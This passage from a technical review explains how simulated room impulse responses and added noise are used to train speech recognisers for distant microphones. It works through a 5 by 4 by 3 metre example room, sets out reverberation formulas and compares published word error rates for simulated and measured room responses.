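An example room is 5 metres long, 4 wide and 3 high. Every surface has an absorption coefficient α of 0.4, meaning it absorbs 40% of the sound energy that hits it. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the amplitude reflection coefficient β is the square root of 1 − α, or about 0.77. The talker and the microphone are 2 metres apart, both 1.5 metres above the floor.

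Sound travels at 343 metres per second, so the direct sound arrives after 2/343 seconds, or 5.8 milliseconds. The talker's image in the floor is 1.5 metres below the floor and 3 metres below the microphone's height. The image is therefore √(2² + 3²), or 3.61, metres from the microphone, and the floor reflection arrives after 10.5 milliseconds. The reflection's amplitude relative to the direct sound is 0.77 × 2/3.61, or about 0.43.

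| Path | Distance (m) | Arrival (ms) | Amplitude relative to direct sound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct | 2.00 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| Floor | 3.61 | 10.5 | 0.43 |
| Ceiling | 3.61 | 10.5 | 0.43 |
| Floor, then ceiling | 6.32 | 18.4 | 0.19 |

The floor and ceiling reflections arrive at the same instant and add up to a single spike of 0.86, because the talker and microphone are exactly halfway up the room. Real talkers are rarely at exactly that height, which is one reason to draw positions at random.

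The RT60 follows from the room's volume V and surface area S. Sabine's formula, with lengths in metres, is

$$\text{RT}_{60} = \frac{0.161\,V}{S\,\alpha}$$

Here V is 60 cubic metres and S is 94 square metres, so the RT60 is 0.161 × 60/(94 × 0.4), or about 0.26 seconds. Eyring's formula replaces α with −ln(1 − α), which makes little difference in rooms with hard surfaces but gives a shorter time when absorption is high. For this room it gives 0.20 seconds. Allen and Berkley found that their simulated rooms agreed well with Eyring's formula, so a program using these settings should produce an RT60 closer to 0.20 seconds.

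The reverberant tail forms as sound arrives from more and more images. Each copy of the room contains one image, so the number of images heard within time t is about the volume of a sphere of radius ct divided by the room's volume V, where c is the speed of sound. About 350 arrivals reach the microphone in the first 50 milliseconds, and about 48,000 in the first 0.26 seconds.

How reverberant a recording sounds depends on the distance between talker and microphone as well as on the RT60. The direct sound weakens with distance, while the reverberation is about equally loud everywhere in the room. The two have equal energy at the critical distance, which is roughly 1 metre in this room, so a table microphone 2 metres away picks up more reflected than direct energy. A headset microphone a few centimetres from the mouth picks up very little reverberation relative to the direct sound.

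A team can also calculate the absorption needed for a chosen reverberation time. A room of this size needs absorption between about 0.14 and 0.29 to have the 0.3 to 0.7 seconds typical of living rooms, so even 0.4 makes it rather dry.

### Random rooms and real distant speech

Ko and colleagues devised the most widely copied recipe for choosing the rooms. They made three sets of simulated rooms, drawing the width and length uniformly from 1 to 10 metres for small rooms, 10 to 30 for medium ones and 30 to 50 for large ones. The height was between 2 and 5 metres. Each room had a single absorption coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8 for all its surfaces. Each set contained 200 rooms, with 100 RIRs per room for different positions of the talker, making 60,000 RIRs in all. For comparison, they collected 325 RIRs measured in real rooms from three public databases.

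They trained on 300 hours of telephone conversation, tripled by speed perturbation, and tested on ordinary telephone speech and on the ASpIRE development set, which contains real recordings from distant microphones. All the systems below had the same amount of training, and all except the first two used equal amounts of clean and reverberant copies of the training data.

| Training data | WER on ASpIRE (%) | WER on telephone speech (%) |
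|---|---:|---:|
| Clean only | 56.3 | 15.4 |
| Simulated medium rooms only | 39.3 | 16.4 |
| Clean and small rooms | 39.4 | 15.2 |
| Clean and medium rooms | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| Clean and large rooms | 41.3 | 15.0 |
| Clean and real RIRs | 38.6 | 14.9 |
| Clean and real RIRs, with diffuse noise | 35.9 | 15.2 |
| Clean and real RIRs, with localised noise | 34.7 | 15.1 |
| Clean and medium rooms, with localised noise | 34.9 | 15.0 |
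| Clean, medium rooms and real RIRs, with localised noise | 34.3 | 15.0 |

Simulated echo accounts for most of the improvement. Medium rooms lowered WER by 15.9 points, and adding localised noise lowered it by another 5.5.

Measured RIRs beat medium simulated rooms by 1.8 points, but the gap shrank to 0.2 once both recipes included localised noise. The remaining difference is probably due to chance. Szöke, Skácel and colleagues (2019), in *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset*, repeated identical training runs with the same software toolkit and saw WER vary by tenths of a point. They had to average five runs to detect a difference of 0.2. Ko and colleagues noticed that their simulated responses lacked the rich late tail of real ones, and the gap may have shrunk because noise masks this difference.

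Room size mattered less than the range of 1 to 50 metres would suggest. Eyring's formula suggests a reason. For a room in the middle of each set, with absorption of 0.5, it gives an RT60 of about 0.18 seconds in the small set, 0.30 in the medium set and 0.35 in the large one. The ceilings stay low, so widening an already wide room adds surface almost as fast as it adds volume. By contrast, lowering the absorption of the medium room from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens its RT60 about sevenfold. Very large rooms may matter mainly because they put the talker too far from the microphone, since two random points in a room 40 metres square are about 21 metres apart on average. The small rooms did best on ASpIRE, which agrees with what Hsiao and colleagues heard when they narrowed their range to 2 to 5 metres.

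Training on reverberant speech alone raised WER on telephone speech from 15.4% to 16.4%, while mixing in clean copies lowered it to 14.9%. On ASpIRE, the recogniser trained only on reverberant speech did about a point better than the one trained on the mixture, so the choice depends on how much close-microphone speech the team expects. A later section discusses the proportions of clean and reverberant speech.

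The gains also held with more data. Starting from about 1,700 hours of telephone speech, Ko and colleagues lowered WER on ASpIRE from 40.9% with clean training to 27.0% with simulated rooms and localised noise. Measured RIRs with diffuse noise gave 27.8%. These two setups differ in noise as well as RIRs, and in the smaller experiment localised noise alone reduced WER by more than this 0.8-point difference.

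### From headset to table microphone

The AMI corpus is closer to the meeting-room team's problem. It contains about 100 hours of meetings, recorded simultaneously by headsets and distant microphones. Ko and colleagues added simulated echo and noise to the headset recordings and used the altered copies as extra training data. On the final test set, WER fell from 45.2% to 42.6% for a single distant microphone and from 22.5% to 21.9% for the headsets. But the distant-microphone system was also trained on real recordings from that microphone, so its result doesn't show how well simulation can replace them.

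*A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tang, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) compared simulated reverberation with real distant recordings as additional training data. A recogniser trained only on headset recordings had a word error rate (WER) of 27.4% on headset speech and 70.3% on distant-microphone speech. Adding copies of the headset recordings with simulated reverberation, from rooms in three size ranges, lowered the distant-microphone WER to 63.3%. Adding real distant recordings lowered it to 45.3%, so simulation gave 7 points of the 25-point reduction achieved with real data. Another method, which learned from untranscribed distant recordings, did slightly better than simulation, at 61.8%.

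Tang and colleagues concluded that reverberation was probably not the main difference between the microphones. As further evidence, they trained a network to remove simulated echo. It reduced WER from 59.3% to 53.1% on headset speech with simulated echo, but only from 70.3% to 70.0% on real distant speech. Both experiments depend on the simulated echo resembling that of the AMI rooms. If it doesn't, the network may have learned to remove the wrong echo.

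In *Far-field ASR without parallel data*, Peddinti, Manohar and colleagues (2016) suspected that overlapping speech caused much of the remaining error. They had examined a random sample of AMI recordings and found many in which people talked at once. In a headset recording the wearer's voice dominates, but at the distant microphone another participant may be just as loud. Convolving one person's headset speech with an RIR doesn't add that second voice.

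Overlapping speech probably explains some of the error, but it can't explain why simulation helped so little in this study, because it helped Szöke and colleagues much more with the same meetings. Like this study, they trained only on headset recordings, which they convolved with simulated RIRs and mixed with steady background noise at SNRs of 10 to 20 decibels. The table compares WER on the distant microphone for the standard development set.

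| Training data | Tang and colleagues (%) | Szöke and colleagues (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Headset only | 70.3 | 60.1 |
| Headset with simulated rooms | 63.3 | 41.7 |
| Including or using only real distant speech | 45.3 | 35.7 |
| Share of the gap that simulation closed | 28% | 75% |

Several differences between the studies could account for this.

Tang and colleagues added no noise, but in Ko and colleagues' experiment, adding noise to speech with simulated echo lowered WER by 5.5 points. *Acoustic Modeling for Overlapping Speech Recognition* (Manohar, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar effect in recordings of dinner parties, although the training data included real distant speech. In that experiment, the choice of noise mattered more than the choice of rooms. Ko and colleagues' generic rooms gave a WER of 75.4% with noise from a public collection and 73.9% with noise from the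 parties. Rooms based on the floor plans of the actual homes gave 75.3% with noise from the parties.

The simulated rooms of Tang and colleagues also seem to have been drier. They drew the reflection coefficient β between 0.2 and 0.8, whereas Ko and colleagues drew the absorption coefficient α from the same range. In Eyring's formula, a room's RT60 is inversely proportional to the logarithm of 1 − α, and 1 − α equals β². The two coefficients are easy to confuse, but if both papers describe their programs correctly, each RT60 in Tang and colleagues' distribution is half the corresponding value in Ko and colleagues'. At the middle of the range, the 5 by 4 by 3 metre room would have an RT60 of 0.15 seconds under Ko and colleagues' recipe and 0.07 seconds under Tang and colleagues', and few meeting rooms are that dry.

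Szöke and colleagues, by contrast, based their simulated rooms on four real rooms chosen to resemble the AMI meeting rooms in type and size. They also kept the microphone 1 to 3 metres from the talker and in direct view. These choices used some knowledge of the target, but mostly things the meeting-room team could reasonably guess.

The recognisers also differed, since Szöke and colleagues used i-vectors and Tang and colleagues did not. I-vectors are short numerical summaries of the speaker and the acoustic surroundings, which help a network adjust to both. On ASpIRE, Peddinti and colleagues had a WER of 34.8% without i-vectors and 30.8% with them, so leaving them out could explain a few points of the difference, but not all of it.

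None of the studies compared here varied these factors one at a time on AMI, so we can't say how much each contributed. The missing noise and the dry rooms seem the most important. The more favourable result is probably the better guide for the meeting-room team, provided the team simulates noise and echo together and keeps the rooms and distances plausible. Even in that result, simulation left a quarter of the gap unclosed, and the recogniser trained on real distant speech still made errors on more than a third of the words.

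### Early systems at scale

The Johns Hopkins University entry in the ASpIRE challenge showed in 2015 that the approach worked with thousands of hours of speech. Peddinti and colleagues made three copies of each telephone recording in the training set and convolved each copy with a randomly chosen RIR, producing about 5,500 hours of speech. They used the same 325 measured RIRs that Ko and colleagues later compared with simulated ones, and added background noise where the databases supplied it. Training took three days on up to 32 graphics processors. With the same network, WER on the development set was 47.6% after training on clean speech and 31.7% after training on the corrupted copies.

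The improved system had a WER of 26.5% on a second set that the organisers supplied during development, but 43.4% on the final evaluation. Szöke and colleagues note that the evaluation recordings varied more in their rooms, while the development recordings varied more in their microphones. A recipe tuned on recordings that vary in one way may therefore work less well on recordings that vary in another, so it is risky to judge it by a single set.

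Google faced the same problem as the meeting-room team before it released its Home loudspeaker. Nobody owned the device yet, so Google had no large collection of speech recorded on it. Kim, Misra and colleagues described the solution in 2017 in *Generation of large-scale simulated utterances in virtual rooms to train deep-neural networks*. They generated about 3 million room configurations and applied them to 18,000 hours of voice queries. The rooms were 3 to 10 metres wide, 3 to 8 long and 2.5 to 6 high, with up to three noise sources. SNR ranged from 0 to 30 decibels with an average of 12, and RT60 ranged from 0 to 0.9 seconds.

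They said they aimed to cover a wide range of uses and favour the typical ones, which amounts to seeking coverage and a rough match. They put little effort into tuning the distributions. They also sampled the RT60 and computed the absorption from it, which gives better control than sampling the absorption. In the 5 by 4 by 3 metre room, only about 15% of absorption values between 0.2 and 0.8 give an RT60 of at least 0.3 seconds.

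These are the results for queries re-recorded through one of three devices in a real room, with the original queries for comparison.

| Test recordings | WER with clean training (%) | WER with simulated rooms (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original queries | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Through the device | 56.3 | 22.1 |
| Through the device, with noise | 76.0 | 34.8 |
| Through the device, with other talkers | 79.0 | 44.8 |

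Simulation more than halved WER, except when other people were talking, when the reduction was somewhat smaller. It did not raise WER on the original queries, perhaps because some simulated rooms had almost no echo or noise and so left the speech nearly clean.

The simulator cut reverberation short because it used only about 4,900 images per source, or eight copies of the room in each direction. In the 5 by 4 by 3 metre room, the farthest image would be about 57 metres away, so the response would end after 0.17 seconds. Even in the largest room it would end after about a third of a second, long before a tail with an RT60 of 0.9 seconds has died away. The gains were large anyway, so they evidently didn't require a complete tail.

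Simulating a new room for every recording takes a lot of computing. Kim and colleagues reported in a later paper on speeding up the simulator that it used about 80% of the training system's processor time, excluding the graphics processors. A smaller team can compute a few thousand RIRs once, store them and choose one at random for each recording.

### Applying the responses correctly

A generator can produce the wrong rooms without giving an error message. This can happen if a team confuses absorption with reflection or copies the wrong published formula. Google's paper gives the conversion from absorption to reflection as β = √(1 − α²), whereas Allen and Berkley's relation gives β = √(1 − α). The difference may be only a misprint, but a team that used Google's version to set an RT60 of 0.2 seconds in the example room would get about 0.6 seconds.

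The safest check is to measure the RT60 of the finished responses. The method that Allen and Berkley preferred adds up the energy that has still to arrive at each moment k:

$$E[k] = \sum_{m \ge k} h[m]^2$$

E falls roughly along a straight line when plotted in decibels, and the RT60 is the time it would take to fall by 60 decibels. If the response ends early, the curve drops steeply near the end, so the team should read the slope from the part before the drop.

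Convolution also delays the speech. A delay of 5.8 milliseconds is harmless, but a long one can put the speech out of line with labels taken from the clean recording. Szöke and colleagues found no benefit from removing the delay in their simulated responses, which was nearly always under 20 milliseconds. Some of their measured responses were off by up to 140 milliseconds. Trimming those is risky, because a cut in the wrong place removes the direct sound and the early reflections. Recognisers that learn from transcripts without timings largely avoid the alignment problem.

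Simulated room responses often amplify the speech, and Szöke and colleagues found that this made strong headset recordings clip heavily. Results on headset speech improved significantly when they scaled each response so that it amplified no frequency. Distant speech may also be much quieter than the training data. Peddinti and colleagues' system had a WER of 38.3% on the ASpIRE development recordings at their original volume and 30.8% after they adjusted the volume to the training average. Randomly varying the volume in training lowered the WER at the original volume to 33.3%. Changes of 6 decibels hardly affected the recognisers that Liang and colleagues tested, but this may not hold for other systems, so a team should test its own.

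Long training recordings should be reverberated with more than one room impulse response. The AMI training set has only 547 long files, each from one speaker, so applying one response per file uses 547 responses, however many are available. When Szöke and colleagues changed the response every few sentences, WER on the distant microphone fell from 43.4% to 41.8%. Changing it only during silences longer than three seconds, which keeps the echo of one room from running into the next, gave 41.7%.

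## How accurate the room simulation must be

The image method models a room as an empty box. More accurate simulators exist, but they take much more computing and need more information about each room. The extra accuracy has so far helped very little in training recognisers that use one microphone. It seems to help more when a separate program cleans up the speech before recognition, though the strongest evidence for this comes from a company that sells such a simulator.

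### What the image method leaves out

The simple image method omits or distorts several things that happen to speech in a real room:

- Sound bends around obstacles, an effect called diffraction. An empty box has no obstacles.
- A room amplifies low frequencies whose waves fit between its walls. In a room 5 metres long, the lowest of these resonances is at 343/(2 × 5), or about 34 hertz. The image method gets the resonances right only for an empty box with rigid walls, and furniture or an irregular shape shifts them.
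- Furniture and rough surfaces scatter sound in many directions, while a mirror-like wall sends it in only one.
- Real materials absorb some frequencies more than others, but the simple method uses one absorption value for all of them.
- People send more sound forwards than backwards, whereas the simulated talker radiates equally in every direction.
- The microphone sits in a device, whose body blocks or delays sound from the far side.

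Some of these omissions are easy to fix. Srivastava, Deleforge and colleagues (2022), in *How to (virtually) train your speaker localizer*, extended the image method with frequency-dependent walls, directional talkers and microphone responses, which added little computation. Diffraction and furniture are harder to include because they require a detailed model of the room and a different way of computing the sound.

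### Rays, waves and the crossover frequency

Geometrical simulation treats sound as rays that travel in straight lines. The image method is one version, and ray tracing is another. A ray tracer sends thousands of rays out from the talker and records when, and how strongly, they reach the microphone. At each surface, the absorption coefficient α and a scattering coefficient s divide the energy E of an arriving ray:

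$$E_{\text{mirror}} = E(1-\alpha)(1-s), \qquad E_{\text{scattered}} = E(1-\alpha)s$$

With an absorption coefficient α of 0.4 and a scattering coefficient s of 0.25, a surface absorbs 40% of the sound energy, reflects 45% like a mirror and scatters 15%. Treating sound as rays is a good approximation when the wavelength is much shorter than the objects in the room. The wavelength is about 9 centimetres at 4,000 hertz, but 1.7 metres at 200 hertz, which is longer than most furniture.

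Wave-based simulation solves the equation for sound pressure numerically at a grid of points throughout the room, so diffraction and resonances appear without special treatment. The grid has to be fine enough for the shortest wavelength. Doubling the highest frequency f doubles the number of points in each of three directions, and it also doubles the number of time steps:

$$\text{work} \propto f^3 \times f = f^4$$

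*GWA* (Tang, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2022), a collection of about 2 million simulated RIRs, used a wave simulation up to 1,400 hertz, with 10.5 grid points per wavelength. In the 5 by 4 by 3 metre room of the previous section, that means a point every 2.3 centimetres, or 4.7 million points in total. Extending the simulation to 8,000 hertz, the highest frequency that 16 kHz recordings can contain, would take about a thousand times as much computation. *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation* (Götz, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) used a recent solver running on graphics processors, but still stopped at 7,000 hertz to limit the computation.

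Hybrid simulators therefore use a wave solver below a crossover frequency and a ray-based method above it. The choice of crossover frequency depends largely on computing time. The sound level jumps at the crossover if the two methods are not calibrated to each other, so Tang and colleagues set both to give the same energy 1 metre from the source.

Their whole collection took about 4,000 hours for the wave part and 2,000 for the rays on one computing node, or roughly 7 and 4 seconds per RIR. The image method is much faster in a box-shaped room. Staub, Meyer-Kahlen and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Geometrical Acoustic Simulator Complexity on a Trained Multisource Localizer*, report that a laptop took 1.26 seconds to simulate a room with 24 pairs of talker and microphone positions and up to 12 reflections per path. In an irregular room, the computation grows exponentially with the number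 of reflections. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PathRIR*, trained a small network to skip unimportant reflections in such rooms. At up to ten reflections per path, it removed 90.5% of the image sources and ran 279 times faster than a common toolkit, with an average error of 37 milliseconds in RT60.

### Wrong parameters and wrong physics

A simulated room can differ from a real one because of parameter error or physics error. Parameter error is a fault in q, such as unrealistic room sizes or reverberation times. Physics error is a fault in the simulator G that no choice of settings can correct. A better simulator reduces only physics error, while reducing parameter error takes almost no effort.

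Götz, Milo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving multichannel speech enhancement through accurate room-acoustic simulations*, used three training sets that help separate the two. They trained SpatialNet, a network that turns the signals from several microphones into cleaned speech, for six microphones on a rigid sphere. An existing recogniser then transcribed the cleaned speech.

- The random set used the image method, with reverberation times of 0.2 to 1.6 seconds and rooms up to 33 metres long and 26 wide. The ranges had the same limits as in the hybrid set.
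- The matched set also used the image method but copied its room sizes, reverberation times and positions from the hybrid set.
- The hybrid set contained 324 furnished living rooms, classrooms and restaurants, with realistic materials, mostly directional sources and a crossover between 1,000 and 2,000 hertz.

The test used about 5,000 utterances convolved with measured RIRs, with noise added at SNRs of 0 to 20 decibels and varying overlap between talkers. The table gives the relative reduction in median WER from using the hybrid set, with 95% confidence intervals.

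| Overlap between talkers | Reduction against random set (%) | Reduction against matched set (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, short pauses | 26.7 (17.2 to 34.2) | 16.7 (6.7 to 25.5) |
| None, long pauses | 21.4 (7.7 to 34.6) | 8.7 (−7.7 to 23.5) |
| 10% | 23.5 (15.0 to 31.4) | 14.2 (5.8 to 22.3) |
| 20% | 33.3 (27.3 to 39.0) | 15.6 (8.2 to 25.0) |
| 30% | 34.6 (28.1 to 40.3) | 22.2 (15.6 to 29.0) |
| 40% | 38.3 (33.3 to 43.2) | 23.5 (17.2 to 30.0) |
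| Overall | 30.0 (25.0 to 31.7) | 16.3 (12.9 to 20.0) |

In absolute terms, the hybrid set lowered the overall median by 4.29 points compared with the random set (3.33 to 4.53) and by 1.93 points compared with the matched set (1.43 to 2.50). The difference, about 2.4 points, is the gain from realistic parameters, which is slightly more than the 1.9 points from everything else the hybrid set added.

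This subtraction is only approximate, because the published intervals come from differences paired by utterance, and medians of paired differences need not add up the way differences between medians do. Suppose better parameters improve three utterances by 0, 1 and 5 points, and better physics then improves them by 5, 1 and 0. The median improvement is 1 point at each step, but the total improvements are 5, 2 and 5, with a median of 5. The two kinds of error may also interact, since accurate physics might help more or less in badly chosen rooms. Testing this would require a fourth set, with random parameters and hybrid simulation.

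The random set covered the full range of room sizes and reverberation times in the realistic rooms, but it did worse than the matched set, which used the same simulator. Its mix of rooms was probably far from realistic. If the draws were uniform, the average random room had a volume of about 940 cubic metres, more than twice that of the largest classroom. Covering the range still produced most of the improvement. The published percentages imply overall median WERs of roughly 14%, 12% and 10% for the three sets, compared with between 73% and 88% without any enhancement.

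The meeting-room team can reduce parameter error without target recordings by using typical dimensions and reverberation times of meeting rooms. The matched set was also based on realistic rooms rather than copies of the test rooms.

The 1.9-point gain can't be credited to the wave solver alone, because the hybrid rooms also had furniture, while the matched ones were empty. The hybrid set also modelled how the sphere blocks and bends sound, while both image-method sets treated the microphones as if they were in open air. Since the test used the real sphere, some of the gain may come from the array model, which a team could add to the image method. The measured RIRs came from only two physical rooms, though in many configurations, and the researchers trained one model per set. The intervals therefore don't show how much the result would vary with other rooms or another training run.

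All the authors work for Treble Technologies, which sells the hybrid simulator. The company launched it in 2023 as a product for generating synthetic audio data, according to AIwire's *Treble Technologies Launches Cloud SDK to Provide Synthetic Data Generation* (2023). The authors were right to test with measured RIRs, but they also chose the simpler simulations that theirs was compared with.

### Enhancement with one microphone

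In *Training DeepFilterNet with Accurate Room Acoustic Simulations Improves Single-Channel Speech Enhancement*, Milo, Götz and colleagues (2026), from the same company, tested speech enhancement with a single microphone. They trained DeepFilterNet3, a network that removes noise and echo, with either hybrid RIRs or the 60,000-RIR collection of simulated box rooms from the previous section. They selected box rooms to match the hybrid set in size and estimated reverberation time. The test used 827 utterances, 284 measured RIRs and an existing recogniser, which had a WER of 2.2% on the clean speech and 16.7% on the degraded speech without enhancement.

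| Training of the enhancement network | WER with image method (%) | WER with hybrid simulation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small speech set | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| Small speech set, echo decay left unaltered | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Full speech set, 30 passes | 14.5 | 12.7 |
| Full speech set, 120 passes | 14.9 | 12.9 |

Hybrid simulation reduced WER by about 12% to 14% in every configuration. Milo and colleagues compared complete simulation pipelines, so room shape, furniture, materials and solver all changed together, and they say they can't attribute the gain to any one factor.

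In *MB-RIRs*, an independent study with the same network, Gusó, Luberadzka and colleagues (2025) changed one factor at a time. They kept the image method and the room shapes but let absorption vary with frequency. They drew a separate reverberation time for each of six frequency bands from distributions fitted to 4,495 measured values. The fitted averages range from 0.67 seconds at 125 hertz to 0.26 seconds at 1,000 hertz, so a single reverberation time can't represent all the bands.

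In one study, 33 expert listeners rated a sample of enhanced speech from 0 to 100. The speech had been convolved with measured room impulse responses before enhancement. Adding frequency-dependent absorption to the simulation raised the average rating from 39.2 to 48.1. Adding directional talkers and a directional receiver as well gave 48.4, which was not a significant improvement. The change in absorption raised an objective measure, the signal-to-distortion ratio, by only 0.03 decibels. The paper's main reported gain of 0.51 decibels is relative to an older collection with a lower sampling rate. The study didn't measure word error rate, so it can't show whether a recogniser would benefit.

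Gusó and colleagues point out that their method may work because it makes the rooms more varied rather than more realistic. They drew the bands independently, so some of their rooms probably have combinations of values that no real room has. A lack of variety also seems to explain their disappointing result with ray-traced RIRs, which came from only 103 detailed, furnished scenes. These RIRs scored 32.5, about the same as the older collection of empty boxes at 33.6.

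### Training the recogniser directly

Both Treble studies used the simulated rooms to train an enhancement network and left the recogniser unchanged. The meeting-room team plans to train the recogniser itself on the simulated speech, and an independent comparison that did this found much smaller differences. For *GWA*, Tang and colleagues at the University of Maryland added echo to the close-microphone AMI training speech and tested on real distant recordings of the meetings.

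| RIRs used in training | WER (%) |
|---|---:|
| None | 64.2 |
| Ray tracing, 103 scanned scenes | 51.2 |
| Image method, empty boxes | 48.4 |
| Geometrical simulation, furnished houses | 48.1 |
| Hybrid simulation, the same houses | 47.7 |
| Measured | 46.6 |

The image method lowered WER by 15.8 points. Replacing it with hybrid simulation in furnished houses lowered WER by another 0.7 points, of which the wave solver contributed 0.4. Differences of a few tenths can arise by chance with this toolkit, so the wave solver may have contributed nothing. Even measured RIRs, which have no physics error, were only 1.8 points better than the image method's empty boxes.

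The same RIRs made a larger difference to enhancement. Speech from a network trained to remove echo scored 8.14 with the hybrid RIRs and 6.01 with geometrical ones, on a scale where higher values mean less remaining echo. A likely reason is that an enhancement network has to reconstruct the clean sound, so it learns precisely how the simulated room altered it. A recogniser only has to output the words, so it can ignore much of that detail.

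In *Synthetic Wave-Geometric Impulse Responses for Improved Speech Dereverberation*, Aralikatti, Tang and Manocha (2022) examined when the wave solver helps to remove echo. They matched the reverberation times of the training RIRs to those of each of four collections of measured RIRs. When training also included measured RIRs, hybrid simulation improved the same echo score by 2% to 23% over geometrical simulation. The gain was largest where most of the energy lay below 250 hertz, which makes physical sense, though four collections are too few to establish the pattern. When training used only simulated RIRs, hybrid simulation was slightly worse than geometrical simulation on one of the four collections.

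### Detailed physics with guessed values

A more detailed simulator has more parameters, so there are more chances for parameter error. In *A Study on More Realistic Room Simulation for Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, Bezzam, Scheibler and colleagues (2020) trained detectors for the phrase "Hey Snips" with either measured RIRs from seven rooms or simulated copies of those RIRs. They tested the detectors on speech re-recorded in an office and counted how often each one missed the phrase. The table shows the change in misses relative to training with the measured RIRs, averaged over ten models per method.

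| Simulation | One absorption value (%) | With absorption by air (%) | With listed wall materials (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image method | +55 | +17 | −1 |
| Ray tracing | +18 | +15 | +52 |
| Both combined | +10 | +5 | +40 |

Adding wall materials closed the gap for the image method but made both versions with ray tracing much worse. Bezzam and colleagues suspect the scattering coefficient, which they guessed from the amount of furniture in each room. That can't be the whole explanation, because ray tracing with a single absorption value used the same guess and did well. The single value came from each room's measured reverberation time, while the material values came from a textbook table and didn't account for the furniture, so the simulated rooms may have had the wrong amount of echo. A team that adds detailed materials should repeat the RT60 check in each frequency band and adjust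 the absorption until the result is plausible.

### Several microphones and the device around them

When two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, sound reaches one at most 0.29 milliseconds before the other. Systems with several microphones use such differences to locate talkers and separate their voices. Simulation errors that hardly change the sound at one microphone can still distort the differences between two. This may be why hybrid simulation's advantage over the matched set in the SpatialNet test was largest when talkers overlapped. The comparison between the two Treble studies is less clear, since the gain with one microphone was nearly as large as the 16.3% gain with six.

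Independent studies of speaker localisation, which estimates a talker's direction, support modelling the microphone. Srivastava and colleagues tested on two-microphone recordings of real people. In one apartment, a system trained with the simple image method placed 77% of talkers within 10 degrees of their true direction, compared with 84% for the extended version and 78% for the extended version without its microphone part. However, using the response of the wrong microphone worsened results in their early experiments, so a team should measure its own device or leave the response out.

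Staub and colleagues used the same spherical microphone as the SpatialNet study and some of the same measured RIRs. Adding the first and second reflections produced most of the improvement in localisation. Going to 12 reflections and modelling the sphere each helped a little more. Randomly moving each image source by up to 10 metres in each direction gave the best results, even though it makes the reflections less accurate. A perfect box produces a regular pattern of reflections that a network can learn to rely on, and the random shifts disrupt that pattern without extra computation. With these settings, performance on measured rooms was close to that on simulated ones, so a wave solver could improve little, at least in localisation.

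The device matters with a single microphone too. In *Quantifying the Effect of Simulator-Based Data Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, Arakawa, Parvaix and colleagues (2024) trained a network to separate voices picked up by a microphone on augmented-reality glasses, then passed its output to a fixed recogniser. WER was 37.6% without separation, 34.0% after training with 8,000 simulated RIRs and 31.8% when the simulated microphone was directional. Training with 1,440 RIRs measured on the glasses in two other rooms also gave 31.8%. Combining half of the measured RIRs with the 8,000 directional simulated ones gave 30.2%.

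The simulator still left out the wearer's head. Arakawa and colleagues report that simulated RIRs reduced WER by 12.6% in a test without a head, compared with 3.5% with one. The error rates printed beside the 12.6% imply a reduction of only 4.5%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Robust speech recognition in AR through infinite virtual rooms with acoustic modeling*, a summary for Google, Lai and Parvaix (2024) recommend adding even a few RIRs measured on the device. The meeting-room team can do this before it has any customers, because it already has the table microphone and can measure RIRs with it in its own office.

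### Noise and simulator errors

Added noise can mask some of a simulator's errors. If a room has an RT60 of 0.6 seconds and the SNR is 15 decibels, the echo of a sound falls below the noise after about 150 milliseconds, and errors in the later tail hardly matter. This may be why localised noise closed most of the gap between simulated and measured RIRs for Ko and colleagues. Noise doesn't mask every error, since the hybrid set kept its lead in the SpatialNet test, which also contained noise. Accuracy may matter most for the direct sound and first reflections and least for the late echo.

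Accuracy probably matters more when simulation replaces a test than when it supplies training data, because a test has to predict performance in particular rooms, while a training set can average over thousands of imperfect ones. In their 2025 study, which also comes from Treble, Götz and colleagues rebuilt two measured rooms in several configurations and compared how well echo removal and distance estimation worked on measured and simulated RIRs. Correlations between measured and simulated results were 0.73 to 0.92 for the wave solver but only 0.10 to 0.56 for a common ray tracer, which also had a cruder loudspeaker model.

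A team can run its own comparison without buying the simulator. *Treble10* (2025) provides more than 3,000 hybrid RIRs from ten furnished rooms. The team could compute image-method RIRs with the same room dimensions, positions and reverberation times. It could then train one recogniser with each set and test both on speech recorded through the table microphone in its own offices. Ten rooms are too few for a final system but enough to indicate whether more accurate simulation lowers WER for this microphone and recogniser.

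## Choosing severity, combining corruptions and keeping clean speech

A basic room simulator seems good enough for training a single-microphone recogniser, so the meeting-room team's remaining choices are mostly settings: how severe to make the corruption, which corruptions to combine in one recording, and how much of the training speech to leave clean.

### How severe the corruption should be

Published recipes use very different noise levels. Likhomanenko and colleagues drew SNRs between 0 and 40 decibels, while *DialogueSidon* (2026), which describes a system for recovering each speaker's track from a recorded dialogue, uses -5 to 20. How a team picks its range probably explains part of the difference. Likhomanenko and colleagues chose theirs by average performance on validation recordings from public collections, which tend to contain little noise or echo, so this method favours mild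 settings.

The most detailed recent treatment of severity comes from Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Mega-ASR*. They took Qwen3-ASR, an openly available recogniser with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained it further on simulated recordings drawn from a set of 2.4 million. One number, the severity s, controls all the corruption in a clip. The generator draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1, converts it to s, and sets every corruption parameter to

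$$\theta = a + (b-a)\,s$$

where a is the mildest value allowed and b the harshest. For example, the chance that a dropout starts in any 20-millisecond frame ranges from 0.05 to 0.3, so a severity of 0.8 gives 0.25.

Xie and colleagues compared four ways of converting u to s. One concentrates clips around medium severity. The table describes the other three, using the coverage bound from the section on how close a simulation must come. In that bound, M is the largest ratio of a condition's frequency in use to its frequency in training, and a smaller M gives a stronger guarantee.

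| Conversion | Clips with severity below 0.2 | Clips with severity above 0.8 | M if the target is the mildest fifth | M if the target is the harshest fifth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| s = u | 20% | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| s = √u | 4% | 36% | unlimited | 3.1 |
| s = u² | 45% | 11% | 4.5 | 10 |

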